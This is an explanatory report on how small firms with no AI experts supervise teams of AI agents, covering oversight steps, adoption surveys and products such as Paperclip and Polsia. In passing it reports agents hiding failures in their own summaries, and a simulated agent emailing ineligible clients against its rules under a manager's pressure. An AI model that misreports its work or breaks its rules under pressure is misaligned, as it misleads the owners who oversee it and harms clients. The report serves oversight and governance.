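# How small firms without AI experts oversee teams of AI agents

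## What does a small firm need in order to oversee a team of AI agents?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions, such as sending an email or changing a record. Vendors now rent out groups of agents, with one for marketing, one for customer questions and one for accounts, and small firms use these groups much as a larger company would use departments. Often only the owner looks at what the agents do, and the owner seldom has any training in AI. Oversight means that a person supervises the agents and can change what they do, or at least the results.

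### Agents, teams and deployers

The language model inside an agent takes in text and produces text, as it does in a chatbot, but the software around it also carries out actions. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a common loop. The model writes a plan, the software carries out an action and returns the result to the model as text, and the model produces the next step. A bookkeeping agent might read an invoice, look up the supplier, enter the amount in the ledger and schedule the payment, without anyone having written down that sequence beforehand. Agents handle more varied work than older office automation, which follows a fixed script, but they are less reliable and harder to interpret.

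An agent team, or multi-agent system, consists of several agents that divide work and pass it to one another. Many teams have a coordinating agent, which splits a goal into tasks, assigns them to the other agents and reports back to the human. According to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, one reason to divide the work is that the firm can set each agent's tools and permissions separately, whereas a single agent would need access to everything. However, the specialist agents generally do not see the whole task, as Reid and colleagues point out, so if the coordinating agent divides it badly, all the work that follows is spoiled.

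A firm that uses an AI system is its deployer. The company that built the system is its developer, or "provider" in *Article 3* of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. A small firm is usually at the end of a supply chain in which one company trains the model, another runs the platform and a third assembles the agents. A firm that builds its own agents is both developer and deployer.

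The instructions a firm gives an agent can affect its behaviour more than the firm may realise. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, simulated a Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff, a compliance consultant who worked two days a month and no security staff. An agent had to email quarterly updates to eligible clients while a manager sent six messages pressing for a bigger number. When the agent's instructions listed the eligibility rules, it wrote to ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs. When they only told it to help with client communications and reporting, it did so in 13 of 15. The model, the records and the pressure were the same in both cases.

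### A furniture shop with five agents

Suppose a six-person online furniture shop rents five AI agents: a coordinator and one each for marketing, customer service, bookkeeping and purchasing. Together they take 200 actions a day. The owner can spend one hour a day supervising them, an average of 18 seconds per action.

A single complaint about a cracked table leg can account for several of those actions. The coordinating agent opens a task and passes it to the customer service agent, which looks up the order, writes to the customer and grants a partial refund. The bookkeeping agent records the refund, and the purchasing agent orders a new leg from the supplier. The owner may see only the line "complaint resolved" in an evening summary, which wouldn't show whether the refund was too generous or the leg was for a different table.

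### The five steps of oversight

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that a system can have a human overseer and still lack reliable oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) draws on law, psychology, philosophy and computer science to identify four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must have the power to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, be in control of their own conduct and want to do the job properly.

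For a firm, it is more practical to split the knowledge condition into three steps: seeing what the agents did, understanding it, and judging whether it is right. The firm also needs a way to stop or undo an action and a person whose job is to do all this. The furniture shop has some form of each, though usually a more limited one than a large company has.

| Step | A large company typically has | The furniture shop has |
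|---|---|---|
| Seeing what the agents did | A central log, automatic alerts and engineers who maintain both | The activity page in the vendor's software and the coordinating agent's summary |
| Understanding it | Engineers who configured the agents and can trace a result to its cause | Plain-language descriptions and the vendor's help desk |
| Judging whether it is right | Accountants, lawyers, auditors and a second reviewer for costly decisions | The owner's knowledge of the trade and an outside accountant a few times a year |
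| Stopping or undoing it | A security team that can cut off an agent's access, with backups to restore | A pause button, the owner's passwords and a phone call to the supplier |
| Having someone whose job it is | Named people for each system, with cover when they are away | The owner, between other duties |

To see what its agents are doing, a small firm needs an audit log, a record of what each agent did, when, and with which tool. A list of only finished actions, such as sent emails, leaves out too much. In Voroshilov's simulation, even with the eligibility rules written down, the agent searched for ineligible contacts in all 15 runs. It emailed such people in only 4, so anyone who checked only the outbox would have seen no sign of trouble in the other 11.

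An agent's own summary is weaker evidence still, because agents sometimes hide failures in their reports. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend comparing summaries with the raw log. That requires a log that separates the agents' actions from the staff's, which many firms lack. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), a position paper on agents in small and medium-sized companies, cites a survey in which 68% of organisations could not clearly tell human activity from agent activity. When an agent works through the owner's login, for example, it is hard to tell its actions from the owner's.

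The person overseeing the agents needs to understand what they are doing, and even a complete log can mean little to its reader. IMDA reports that before a person approves a complex command in the coding agent made by Tencent, the Chinese technology company, the software explains in ordinary language what the command will do and what side effects it will have. The shop's owner needs the same kind of explanation before approving a ledger entry or a change to an advertising budget.

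Explanations of *why* an agent acted are less dependable. Mitchell and colleagues consider it effectively impossible in some cases to say why an agent chose a particular tool, and IMDA warns that the reasoning a model writes out may not match what drove its action. A non-expert does better to focus on what changed and what will follow from it.

Small firms have an advantage in judging agents' work. Koch and Wellbrock argue that a firm can buy a model but not the working knowledge of its own invoices, suppliers and awkward customers. A shop owner may notice at once that a supplier's price is too high or that a delivery promise is impossible, while a reviewer at a large company's head office might not.

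Owners lose this advantage when agents do work outside the owner's trade. IMDA mentions people who have agents write software that they lack the engineering knowledge to review. At the furniture shop, the owner is probably most likely to miss the bookkeeping agent's mistakes, since a wrong tax code looks much like a right one. Even an expert would miss some errors. In Voroshilov's runs without any pressure, the agent followed its rules and each email looked fine when read alone. But the firm could not have proved that about a tenth of the recipients were eligible, because duplicate records contradicted each other.

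**Stopping and undoing.** Sterz and colleagues argue that a person who can only watch is not an effective overseer, and that a stop button that does not work gives an overseer no power. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, emergency switches and rollbacks might not be effective against agents, and may be useless once an agent has taken a consequential, irreversible step.

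An action is reversible if the firm can undo it fully and cheaply after finding an error. Changing a product description on the shop's website is reversible, but emailing a customer is not, and placing an order may bind the shop to a contract. Pausing the purchasing agent prevents further orders but doesn't cancel those already placed. Large companies face the same limit, but a mistaken order for 80 wardrobes that would be a nuisance to them could empty the shop's bank account.

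**A small firm needs someone whose job is to oversee the agents.** PwC Singapore, part of the international accounting and consulting network, uses three coordinated agents to draft sections of internal reports. IMDA's account of the system lists four separate human roles: an owner for the use case, a technology risk team, the group that builds and monitors the agents, and specialists who review each draft. In the furniture shop, one person fills all four roles for five agents, some of which spend money.

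Even following guidance for smaller companies would take more people than the shop has. Koch and Wellbrock propose a "minimal" set of 14 governance measures, which includes a business owner and a technical owner for each agent, and the shop has nobody to be the technical owner. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, working in shifts and having the agent's work reviewed by someone who doesn't benefit from its approval. A sole overseer has nobody to rotate with, and the shop's owner benefits from every approval that lets an order ship.

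European law sets out similar requirements. In the European Commission's text of the AI Act, *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a system be able to monitor it, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. *Article 26* covers the fifth step by requiring the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Both articles cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which would leave out most of what a furniture shop's agents do. Neither article applies yet. *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the start of the high-risk rules as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

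### Oversight capacity and reliable agents

Oversight capacity is the time, information, skill and authority a firm has to notice and correct its agents' errors before they do harm. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) lists similar requirements for reviewers: visibility, expertise, authority and the practical capacity to act. It warns that without these, governance can become paperwork with no real control. A firm needs to be able to both notice and correct errors, since strength in one does not make up for a gap in the other. For example, an owner who finds a mistaken payment in a perfect log cannot prevent the loss without a way to recall the payment.

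The reliability of the agents also matters, separately from how well the owner supervises them. Suppose the shop's agents get 5% of their 200 daily actions wrong, which makes 10 errors a day. If the owner's detection rate, the share of errors a reviewer finds, is 50%, then 5 errors get through. Agents that fail on 1% of actions would make only 2 errors a day, even with no supervision. If the errors are equally costly, the shop gains more from using the better agents than from having the owner review the first team's work.

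A small firm needs to know how often its team of agents makes errors. Suppose the owner checks 30 randomly chosen actions and finds no errors. A team with a 5% error rate would pass that test about one time in five (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). To bring that chance below 5%, the owner would have to check 59 actions and find no errors. Both figures assume that the owner recognises every error.

The vendor's tests are of limited help because an agent's behaviour depends on the deployer's circumstances. Voroshilov gave the same agent different sets of client records. With one set, the agent under pressure ignored the rule about investor classification but followed the one about marketing consent. With another, it ignored the consent rule in all 15 runs. Testing agents individually also does not test the team, and Reid and colleagues stress that safe agents do not necessarily make a safe team. A deployer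 could test the whole setup itself, but Mitchell and colleagues judge comprehensive testing of agents too expensive for most deployers.

*Regulating AI Agents* includes the objection that effective oversight can be burdensome enough to undermine the reason for using agents, which is that they work on their own. If the furniture shop needed four hours of checking a day, the owner might sensibly go back to doing some of the work by hand. How much one hour of checking achieves depends on the limits of human attention and on which of the 200 actions the owner checks.

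### What kinds of evidence exist

Surveys can show how many firms report using agents and how ready their owners feel. Incident reports show what can go wrong, but rarely how often, because firms have reason to keep failures quiet to protect their reputations. In July 2025, Reid and colleagues found little data on real-world failures of agent systems. Experiments can measure how many errors a reviewer catches, but the reviewers tend to be students or software developers.

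Few researchers have observed a small firm running a team of AI agents. Voroshilov found that earlier work on smaller organisations was conceptual, and his own experiment used a single agent in a fictional company. Koch and Wellbrock state that their framework is based on existing literature and still needs field testing. IMDA's case studies describe real deployments, but the companies involved contributed the case studies, and many of those companies are large or sell AI.

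Detection rates measured elsewhere could be too high or too low for the furniture shop. A rate from a company with specialist reviewers is probably too high for the shop's accounts, while a rate from students with no experience selling furniture may well be too low for its customer emails.

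## How many small firms use AI agents, and are they ready to supervise them?

Most surveys of small firms measure AI use in general, so a firm where someone drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one where agents keep the accounts. Depending on the survey, the share of firms using any AI in late 2025 and 2026 ranged from under 20% to 76%. The share using agents is much smaller, probably a few per cent, and none of the surveys measures how many firms run teams of agents.

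### Estimates of AI use

The broadest American figures come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which samples 1.2 million businesses. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* reports that between 17% and 20% of businesses were using AI from December 2025 to May 2026. The rate was 37% for firms with at least 250 employees and under 20% for those with four or fewer. Use grew over those months among firms with 20 or more employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. In retail, the furniture shop's sector, about 14% of businesses used AI.

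The bureau also asked firms a longer set of AI questions between November 2025 and January 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper on the answers, reports that 18% of firms used AI. Of those, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, most commonly sales and marketing.

Surveys aimed at small businesses give much higher figures. Goldman Sachs' *AI Presents a Major Opportunity for Small Businesses* (2026) reports that 76% of 1,256 participants in the bank's support programme for business owners use AI. *Empowering Small Business* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports 66%, up from 23% in 2023. O'Bannon's *Small Business Owners Are More Confident in Their Own Companies* (2026) reports about the same share from a survey by Gusto, a payroll company that sells to small firms.

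Other estimates are in between. Fed Small Business' *2026 Report on Employer Firms* (2026), based on the Federal Reserve Banks' yearly credit survey, has 46%. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation (2026) and the polling company Ipsos asked workers instead of owners, and half said they used AI at work. In Australia, Saadeldin (2026), in *AI adoption insights*, reports 43% from the government-backed National AI Centre's monthly tracker, and NAB's *Beyond the Hype* (2026), from National Australia Bank, has around 40%. Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin (2026), in *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI*, found 61% in a survey for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. (SMEs are small and medium-sized enterprises.)

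| Source | Who answered | When | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau | US businesses of all sizes, nationally representative | Dec 2025 to May 2026 | The business used AI in any function in the past two weeks | 17% to 20% |
| Saadeldin | At least 400 Australian SMEs a month, weighted to match the country | Dec 2025 to Feb 2026 | Some level of adoption | 43% |
| Fed Small Business | 6,525 US firms with 1 to 499 employees, not a random sample | Sept to Nov 2025 | The business or its employees use AI | 46% |
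| U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation | 1,070 workers at US firms of 2 to 499 people, random sample | May 2026 | The worker uses AI at work | 50% |
| Bianchini and colleagues | 2,018 SMEs in 12 countries, reached through online platforms | Late 2025 to early 2026 | The firm uses AI | 61% |
| Goldman Sachs | 1,256 participants in its own programme | Jan to Feb 2026 | The business uses AI | 76% |

### Why the estimates differ

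Some of these samples over-represent firms that were likely to use AI anyway. Owners who join a bank's business programme are probably keener than most to try new tools. Bianchini and colleagues warn against treating their results as representative. They found respondents through companies such as Amazon and Rakuten, so every firm in the sample already did business online. They also gave each country equal weight, so each of the 23 American firms counts as much as about 60 of the 1,376 Japanese ones.

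Adoption rates also depend on whether they count firms or workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three American surveys from late 2025. About 18% of firms had adopted AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI for work, and about 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. These figures are compatible because firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but employ only about 27% of workers.

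A hypothetical economy has 99 firms with five workers each and one firm with 500. If 18 of the small firms and the large one use AI, then 19% of firms use it, but 59% of workers (590 of 995) are at a firm that does. The 19% is the relevant figure for a question about small firms.

Firm size cannot explain the whole gap, though. The Census Bureau reports a rate under 20% for firms with four or fewer employees, while the foundation's poll reports 43% for workers at firms of two to nine people. These groups overlap heavily, so much of the difference probably comes from what each survey asked and who was asked.

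Wording affects the results even within the Census survey. Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", so a firm that used it only to draft emails could truthfully answer no. The bureau then changed the question to cover any business function. Allen reports that the rate in manufacturing more than doubled, rising by 7.5 percentage points. The new question still covers only the past two weeks, so it misses occasional users.

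A worker may also use AI without the firm counting itself as a user. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, five percentage points more than the share that used it in a business function.

Some owners aren't sure what counts as using AI. For *AI Adoption Among Small Businesses*, Sanchez-Moyano, Holmes and Simms (2026) read more than 8,500 written answers from the Federal Reserve's 2024 credit survey. Nearly 40% of respondents were using AI or planning to. One owner answered "Not really" and then mentioned automatic suggestions in marketing materials. Another complained that the firm's bookkeeping software had added AI features that the user could not switch off. If vendors add agents to existing products in the same way, a firm could end up deploying agents without deciding to.

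The surveys also differ in whether they include sole traders. The foundation's polls and the *2026 Report on Employer Firms* leave them out, while the 2024 credit survey included firms with no employees. OECD's *Generative AI and the SME Workforce*, a representative survey of over 5,000 SMEs in seven countries, included one-person businesses and found that 31% of SMEs used generative AI in late 2024. The smallest firms tend to use AI less, so leaving out sole traders probably raises the reported rate of AI use. No two of these surveys differ only in whether they include sole traders, so the size of the effect is unknown.

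JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* uses a stricter definition, counting only firms that pay for AI, and reports a much lower figure. Of the small businesses that started in 2025, 6.5% paid for an AI service from the outset, compared with 1.2% of those that started in 2019. These figures exclude firms that used only free tools or began paying later.

Allen considers the Census survey the best source for the share of American businesses that have adopted AI. The surveys of workers also matter for oversight, because an owner is responsible for work that employees do with AI even if the firm has not formally adopted it.

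### How many firms use agents

Bluehost, a web host that also markets AI products to small businesses, surveyed 350 owners and found that 79% had heard of AI agents and 16%, or 56 owners, had one doing real work in the business. It also reports that 87% use at least one AI tool, well above the figure in any of the broader surveys. These owners therefore seem to use AI more than most, so the 16% is probably too high for small firms in general.

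Upwork, a freelance marketplace, surveyed 750 American business leaders, including 195 at companies with 10 to 99 employees. TechInformed reports that 41% of this smaller group were piloting agents for decision support and 34% for automating workflows. Agents had moved beyond the pilot stage most often in data analytics, at 27%. These companies are probably not typical, since the Census Bureau finds that only about a fifth of all businesses use any AI. The leaders may also have meant different things by "AI agent", since only 69% were very or extremely confident that their own leadership team agreed on what one is.

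Sources with less to sell suggest that fewer small firms use agents. Saadeldin lists agentic AI among the applications that remain "largely untapped" by Australian SMEs. In November 2026, Dynamic Business' *Six operational guardrails every business needs before handing tasks to AI agents* reported that 43% of small Australian businesses were using AI but "almost nobody" was using agents. Neither source gives a percentage for agents. The 43% matches the tracker's figure for December to February, so the November report may describe the start of the year.

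Bianchini and colleagues sort firms by how complex their AI tools are and how widely they use them. Of the firms that used AI, 76% were "novices" with simple, off-the-shelf tools for isolated tasks. Firms that combined complex, tailored tools, which can include agents, were either "explorers" (5%), which used them for specific functions, or "champions" (3.6%), which used them across the organisation. If those two percentages also refer to AI users, the two groups make up about 5% of all firms surveyed. Some firms in these two groups may have no agents, and some firms with simpler tools may have bought an agent ready-made.

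In the foundation's poll, 6% of small-business workers who use AI said they used it to automate workflows with minimal human involvement. Since half of all workers use AI, that is about 3% of the total. This figure is also only a rough guide to agent use, because some of these workflows might be an older kind of automation with one AI step, and workers might not know about an agent that the owner had set up.

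These figures suggest that only a few per cent of small firms were using agents in the first half of 2026. The estimate is rough, and it could already be out of date if vendors have since built agents into software that small firms use.

**Agent teams** are even harder to count. Bluehost's figure covers owners who have deployed at least one agent, so it would include a firm with a single website assistant. For a rough comparison, the furniture shop has agents in four functions, and the Census figures show that 43% of firms using AI had it in four or more. Those firms make up about 8% of all firms, including large ones, and most of them may be using chatbots rather than agents. A small firm with an agent in every department is therefore probably unusual.

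### How ready firms are to supervise agents

The surveys mostly cover skill, which is one element of oversight capacity, and their questions are about AI in general, not agents specifically. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 49% of the owners using AI named a lack of technical expertise as a challenge, and 73% of all owners said they would benefit from more training and resources. In Australia, fewer than one in five SMEs believe their workforce is well prepared for AI, according to NAB's *Unlocking AI Potential* (2026).

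Many firms look for digital skills informally. Bianchini and colleagues found that 32% relied on internet searches, 29% hired consultants, 24% asked people they knew and about one in five used generative AI. Generative AI can help an owner learn what a setting does, but it is a weak way to check whether an AI agent's work is correct, because it may make the same mistakes as the agent.

**Training.** The U.S. Chamber of Commerce reports that 95% of small businesses using AI are working to improve their employees' skills, and that 47% provide on-the-job training. Yet only about one in ten workers in its foundation's poll recalled being offered formal AI training. The gap may partly be because the poll included workers at firms that don't use AI, and because an owner might count ten minutes of showing a colleague how to use a chatbot as training. The OECD's survey is closer to the workers' account.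 It found that in late 2024, a third or fewer of the SMEs using generative AI were taking measures to train staff.

**Written rules.** At most a third of firms were setting internal guidelines for generative AI, and only 2% of SMEs prohibited its use. Many firms seem to have neither a ban nor rules, which leaves employees to decide what is acceptable. In Singapore, a Ministry of Manpower survey of 2,560 workplaces in early 2026 found that smaller firms concentrated on training (46.6%) and providing tools (41.1%), while larger firms were moving on to governance frameworks (37.5%), TechNode Global reports.

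About half of the Australian businesses using AI check its output before it affects customers, according to Saadeldin. This was the most common safeguard in the tracker. Owners who said they check could be reading every message or glancing at one in fifty.

These answers may also make firms look better prepared for agents than they are. Bluehost found that most small-business AI use happens in a single chat window, with owners copying the results into their websites, emails and proposals. An owner who pastes a reply into an email has seen it, even without a formal review process. When an agent sends the email itself, the owner no longer sees it along the way and has to set up a check instead.

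Owners cannot supervise AI tools that staff adopt without telling them. In the foundation's poll, 19% of workers said that employees exploring tools for themselves had mostly driven adoption at their workplace, while 11% credited guidance from the organisation. In a companion survey of 750 small-business owners and operators, which also excluded sole proprietors, 29% said that leadership had mostly driven adoption, 26% said it came equally from leadership and employees, and 19% said it came mostly from employees (Fwu and Cosar, 2026). At some firms, owners may think they are directing the use of AI when their staff are choosing the tools.

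Agents make this a bigger problem because an employee who connects one to the shop's email or accounts also lets it act there. Limiting that access is basic security work, which many small firms neglect. Bianchini and colleagues found that 46% of the firms they studied had minimal or no security measures, and that only a small minority regularly reviewed who had access to what.

In Upwork's survey, 62% of leaders at companies with 10 to 99 employees were very or extremely confident about handing high-stakes tasks to agents, but Upwork did not test whether they could spot an agent's mistakes. Owners without AI seem more wary. About 65% of the Australian SMEs that had not adopted AI cited distrust of its decisions or a strong wish to keep humans in control. The owners most inclined to supervise agents closely may therefore be among the least likely to use them.

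None of these surveys reports how many hours owners spend checking AI output, what share of its errors they catch, how many agents each person oversees, or how many firms keep an audit log and have tested their stop button. The closest figure to an error rate comes from the Federal Reserve's survey, in which 46% of the firms using AI named accuracy as a challenge. That figure reflects the firms' own experience of the tools and doesn't show how many mistakes they missed.

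## How are agents set up as departments, and what can the owner see?

An owner with no training in AI has three main ways to get a team of agents. A hosted service can run most of the business, an open-source program can organise agents that the owner supplies, and some business software companies now sell agents that connect to a firm's existing tools. These products differ in how much of the agents' work the owner can see and in what happens when the owner doesn't respond.

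### Three kinds of product

Polsia is a hosted service. Its agents handle engineering, marketing and operations with minimal human oversight, according to *This AI generates $689K*, Mixergy's interview with Polsia's founder, Ben Cera. Cera has no employees and runs Polsia itself with agents. Customers can bring a business idea or, as the technology site Noqta reports, click "Surprise me" and let the AI choose one.

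Paperclip is a free, open-source program that owners run on their own computer or server. It comes without agents, so the owner connects existing ones, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, and Paperclip arranges them in an organisation chart with a chief executive at the top. Paperclip's *Open-source orchestration for zero-human companies* advertises installation with a single command, but that command needs developer tools that a shop owner is unlikely to have.

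Symphony is made by the website builder Wix, and TechRadar's *Wix launches Symphony* describes it as a standalone platform for small and medium-sized businesses. Its agents connect to the tools a firm already uses, including its calendar, inbox, customer records and payments, according to Wix's *Your business. Now in symphony*. The owner talks to a single coordinating agent, which passes work to the others "invisibly". Wix presents this as a convenience, saying owners should "never have to think about which agent is handling what".

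### One task in Paperclip

Suppose the furniture shop used Paperclip and wanted to sell 40 garden tables before winter. Paperclip's *Delegation* sets out what would happen.

1. The owner enters the goal.
2. At its next heartbeat, the "CEO" agent reads the goal, writes a plan and submits it for approval. A heartbeat is a moment when Paperclip starts an agent, either on a schedule or in response to an event such as a new assignment. Between heartbeats, the agent is normally not running.
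3. The owner approves the plan, rejects it or asks for a revision.
4. The CEO agent splits the approved plan into tasks and assigns them. The marketing agent might get a sale email to write, for instance. If no agent suits a task, the CEO agent can ask to "hire" one, which means creating another agent.
5. Each assignment triggers a heartbeat for the agent that receives it. That agent does the work and posts updates on the task's ticket, a page with the task's status and messages.
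6. The CEO agent checks progress at each of its heartbeats and escalates any problem it cannot resolve to the owner.

In this sequence the owner approves the plan but not the individual actions. If the plan includes emailing past customers, the marketing agent can write and send the email without showing it to the owner, unless the owner has set up an approval step for emails. In a team of three to five agents, the CEO agent assigns all the work directly. In larger teams, "manager" agents divide the work further, but the owner still deals only with the CEO agent.

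Some work starts without a new goal. For example, an owner can create a Paperclip "routine" that opens a task every weekday at 9am and starts the agent assigned to it. The owner can also pause an agent, shut it down permanently or move a task to another agent at any time, according to Paperclip's *Approvals*.

### Which controls are on from the start

Paperclip's marketing compares the owner to a board of directors, with the final say over plans, hires and budgets. Some of these powers work by default, but others take effect only after the owner configures them.

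| Control | State at the start | What the owner has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the CEO agent's plan | On | Read the plan and decide |
| Approval of new agents | Paperclip's own pages disagree | Check the setting |
| Budget cap | No cap | Set one for the company and for each agent |
| Warning at 80% of a cap, pause at 100% | On once a cap exists | Open Paperclip to see the warning |
| Approval before a purchase | Off | Write the rule into each agent's instructions |
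| Approval before emails and posts | Depends on the owner's choices | Decide which actions must wait |
| Log of changes made in Paperclip | On | Read it |

Paperclip's *Handle board approvals for hires* begins by telling owners to turn on the setting that requires their approval for new agents, and warns that agents can otherwise create new agents immediately. The older homepage, however, says this approval is required by default. A ready-made company that the owner imports brings its own setting. Paperclip's setup instructions for AI assistants, reposted on SkillsMP, cover both settings. If approval is on, they tell the assistant to approve the first hire, the CEO agent, on the grounds that the user has just asked for it.

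**Budgets** need the most care. The *Costs* page in Paperclip's software reads "Unlimited budget" until the owner sets a cap. The guide to that page says an agent won't spend more than the owner allows, but a newer page, Paperclip's *Set a budget for every agent. Get a receipt for every run*, explains that it can, because Paperclip adds up the cost after each run finishes. If an agent with a $50 cap has spent $47 and its next run costs $6, it stops at $53, or higher if other runs were under way.

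Overshooting the spending cap by a few dollars matters little. The bigger problem is that the cap never triggers for agents that run on a flat-rate Claude or ChatGPT subscription, because Paperclip records each of those runs as costing $0. The subscription limits the owner's bill, but the cap can't stop an agent that is stuck in a loop.

The cap is also a poor limit on what a shop spends on stock, because Paperclip tracks what the owner pays AI companies to run the agents. The purchasing agent might use a few cents' worth of AI to order $8,000 of timber, and the order would not count towards the cap unless someone entered it as a cost.

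The owner needs an approval step to control purchases. Paperclip's *Require board approval before an agent spends money* gives a sample rule that the agent must ask before any one-time spend of $25 or more and before any new subscription. However, Paperclip cannot detect that an agent is about to spend money. The rule is text in the agent's instructions, and the guide acknowledges that a model can ignore it. It recommends the budget cap as a backstop, but a cap on AI costs would not stop the timber order.

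Agents that run on Claude Code have another control switched off by default. Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it acts. Paperclip runs it with nobody at the keyboard, so Paperclip's *Claude Code* page lists skipping these requests as the default. Paperclip also allows up to 300 steps in a single heartbeat.

The owner has to open Paperclip to see approval requests and budget warnings, because it doesn't send either to outside chat services unless the owner builds a connection. Paperclip's *Set a monthly budget and enforce it* explains this for budgets. Missing a budget warning is riskier than missing an approval request, because the agent keeps working after a warning, while work that needs approval should wait. An agent that pauses when it hits its monthly cap on the 30th starts again on the 1st, unless the owner has also paused it by hand.

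### Polsia's nightly cycle

Polsia asks much less of its customers. According to Noqta, a "CEO" agent starts up each night and reviews every business on the platform. The system then fixes bugs, sends marketing emails, runs paid advertisements, answers customers and adjusts the strategy. In the morning the owner receives a summary, and the work continues whether or not they reply.

If the furniture shop's owner were ill for a week, a new plan in Paperclip would wait for approval, although agents would continue with work the owner had already approved. Polsia would run seven more nightly cycles, and it would have sent the emails and spent the advertising money before the owner read each summary. The owner could undo little of that work, even though they could still change what Polsia did the next night.

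Mixergy gives Polsia's price as $50 a month plus 20% of the customer's revenue. On Product Hunt, a site where companies present new software, Polsia quoted $49 for 30 days of daily cycles. One user there argued that the price made sense only for beginners who didn't know how to use other tools. If so, the service appeals mainly to people who are least able to check its work.

The revenue share may also give Polsia different interests from the owner's. Suppose the shop sells a table for $200 that cost $170 to make and deliver. If the 20% applies to that sale, Polsia receives $40 and the shop loses $10. A morning summary could accurately report strong sales without showing that the shop is losing money on them.

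Estimates of Polsia's size vary, and they seem to come from the company. *How a Solo Founder Cloned Himself With AI*, a newsletter article by henrythe9th, reports about 6,000 companies and $6.3 million in annualised revenue. henrythe9th had asked to interview Cera, who suggested interviewing his AI agent instead. Noqta reports more than 7,600 businesses and nearly $10 million. Neither count shows how many of these businesses have customers or staff, and many may be experiments, since anyone can start one with a click. The counts are therefore weak evidence of how many established small firms have handed work to agent teams.

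### What a role consists of

In Paperclip, a role is a set of configuration fields: the agent's name, title, place in the organisation chart, description of what it can do, budget, permissions, and settings for the program that runs it. A guide to Paperclip hosted by Mintlify calls an agent a "fully-defined employee" and gives the example "Sarah Chen, Senior Engineer".

The sample configuration on Paperclip's Claude Code page is much plainer. The instructions for an engineering lead are "You are the engineering lead. Work carefully and report progress." The other fields specify the model, a folder of files, an access key and some limits on each run. Real instructions are often longer, but the parts are similar:

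- **Instructions** are text that the model receives when it runs. They can include a job title, the firm's rules and a checklist.
- **Tools** are the programs and accounts that the agent can use, such as a web browser or the shop's ledger.
- **Memory** consists of saved conversations and files. Paperclip resumes an agent's earlier Claude Code session when it can and otherwise starts a new one.
- **Permissions** determine what the agent can read or change, and depend largely on which passwords and keys it holds.

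If the owner changed an agent's title from "engineering lead" to "finance lead", the same model would run. The new title might affect the tone and focus of its answers, but it would not add any knowledge of accounting or the local tax rules. A finance agent can still be better at the shop's accounts than a general one, but any advantage would come from what it has been given, such as the shop's list of tax codes, a connection to the ledger and examples of correctly entered invoices.

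Agents with different titles often use the same model. In a sample company on Paperclip's older homepage, the chief executive and the chief operating officer both run on Claude. Where the models differ, the finance agent may have the weaker one. The Costs guide recommends the most capable model for the CEO agent and suggests that cheaper models are often good enough for routine work such as processing data. Bookkeeping can look like routine work, but a wrong tax code could cost the shop more than a badly worded plan.

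A description of an agent's abilities doesn't guarantee that it has them either. When the CEO agent proposes a new hire, it gives the owner a free-text description of what the new agent would be able to do. This description states what the role should cover and isn't based on a test. The owner can more usefully check which model the new agent would use, which accounts it could reach and how much it could spend.

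### What the owner reads and what the system records

By default, the owner mostly sees text written by agents. Polsia's owner gets a morning summary, Symphony's owner converses with the coordinating agent, and Paperclip's owner reads plans, ticket comments and escalations. Even a request to approve a purchase includes the agent's own account of why it is needed, what could go wrong and which alternatives the agent considered.

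These accounts can be incomplete without containing a false statement. *How to Audit What Your AI Coding Agent Actually Did* points out that a coding agent's summary may leave out a failed command or a skipped step. Its author, ludoonus, makes an auditing tool and so has a reason to stress the problem, but the guide's point matches the earlier finding that agents sometimes hide failures in their reports.

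Paperclip also keeps records that don't depend on an agent's description of its work. Paperclip's *Activity Log* page describes a permanent list of changes, each with a time, the name of whoever made it and details such as the old and new values. A separate transcript of each run shows the agent's commands and their results. The log covers changes inside Paperclip, such as a task moving from one agent to another. To see what an agent did in the shop's ledger, the owner would need to check the transcript or the ledger itself.

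Suppose a customer is owed a $40 refund and the bookkeeping agent pays $400. The owner could look for the mistake in four places.

| Record | What it might show | What the owner needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's comment on the ticket | "Refund issued for order 1182" | Nothing special, but the error isn't visible |
| Paperclip's activity log | The bookkeeping agent marked the task as done at 14:02 | Where to find the log, but the error isn't visible |
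| The transcript of the run | A refund command with the amount 40000, then a success message | How to read commands, and that the amount is in cents |
| The payment company's website | A refund of $400 to the customer | What the customer was owed |

The transcript has the most detail about how the error happened, but it is the hardest to read. Claude Code stores its transcripts as structured data files in a folder that most people never open, and a single task can include hundreds of commands. Amounts of money can also be confusing because software often stores them in cents. In Paperclip's budget commands, for example, 10000 means $100. An owner who didn't know this might mistake 40000 for a reference number. Reading transcripts takes some familiarity with programming, or at least patience and someone to ask for help.

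Paperclip's **cost pages** are easier to follow, and an owner who can read a phone bill can probably understand them. They show spending in dollars by agent, project and model. A sudden rise can mean that an agent is stuck or has taken on more work than expected. But the cost pages would not reveal the $400 refund, because its AI charges would be about the same as for a $40 one.

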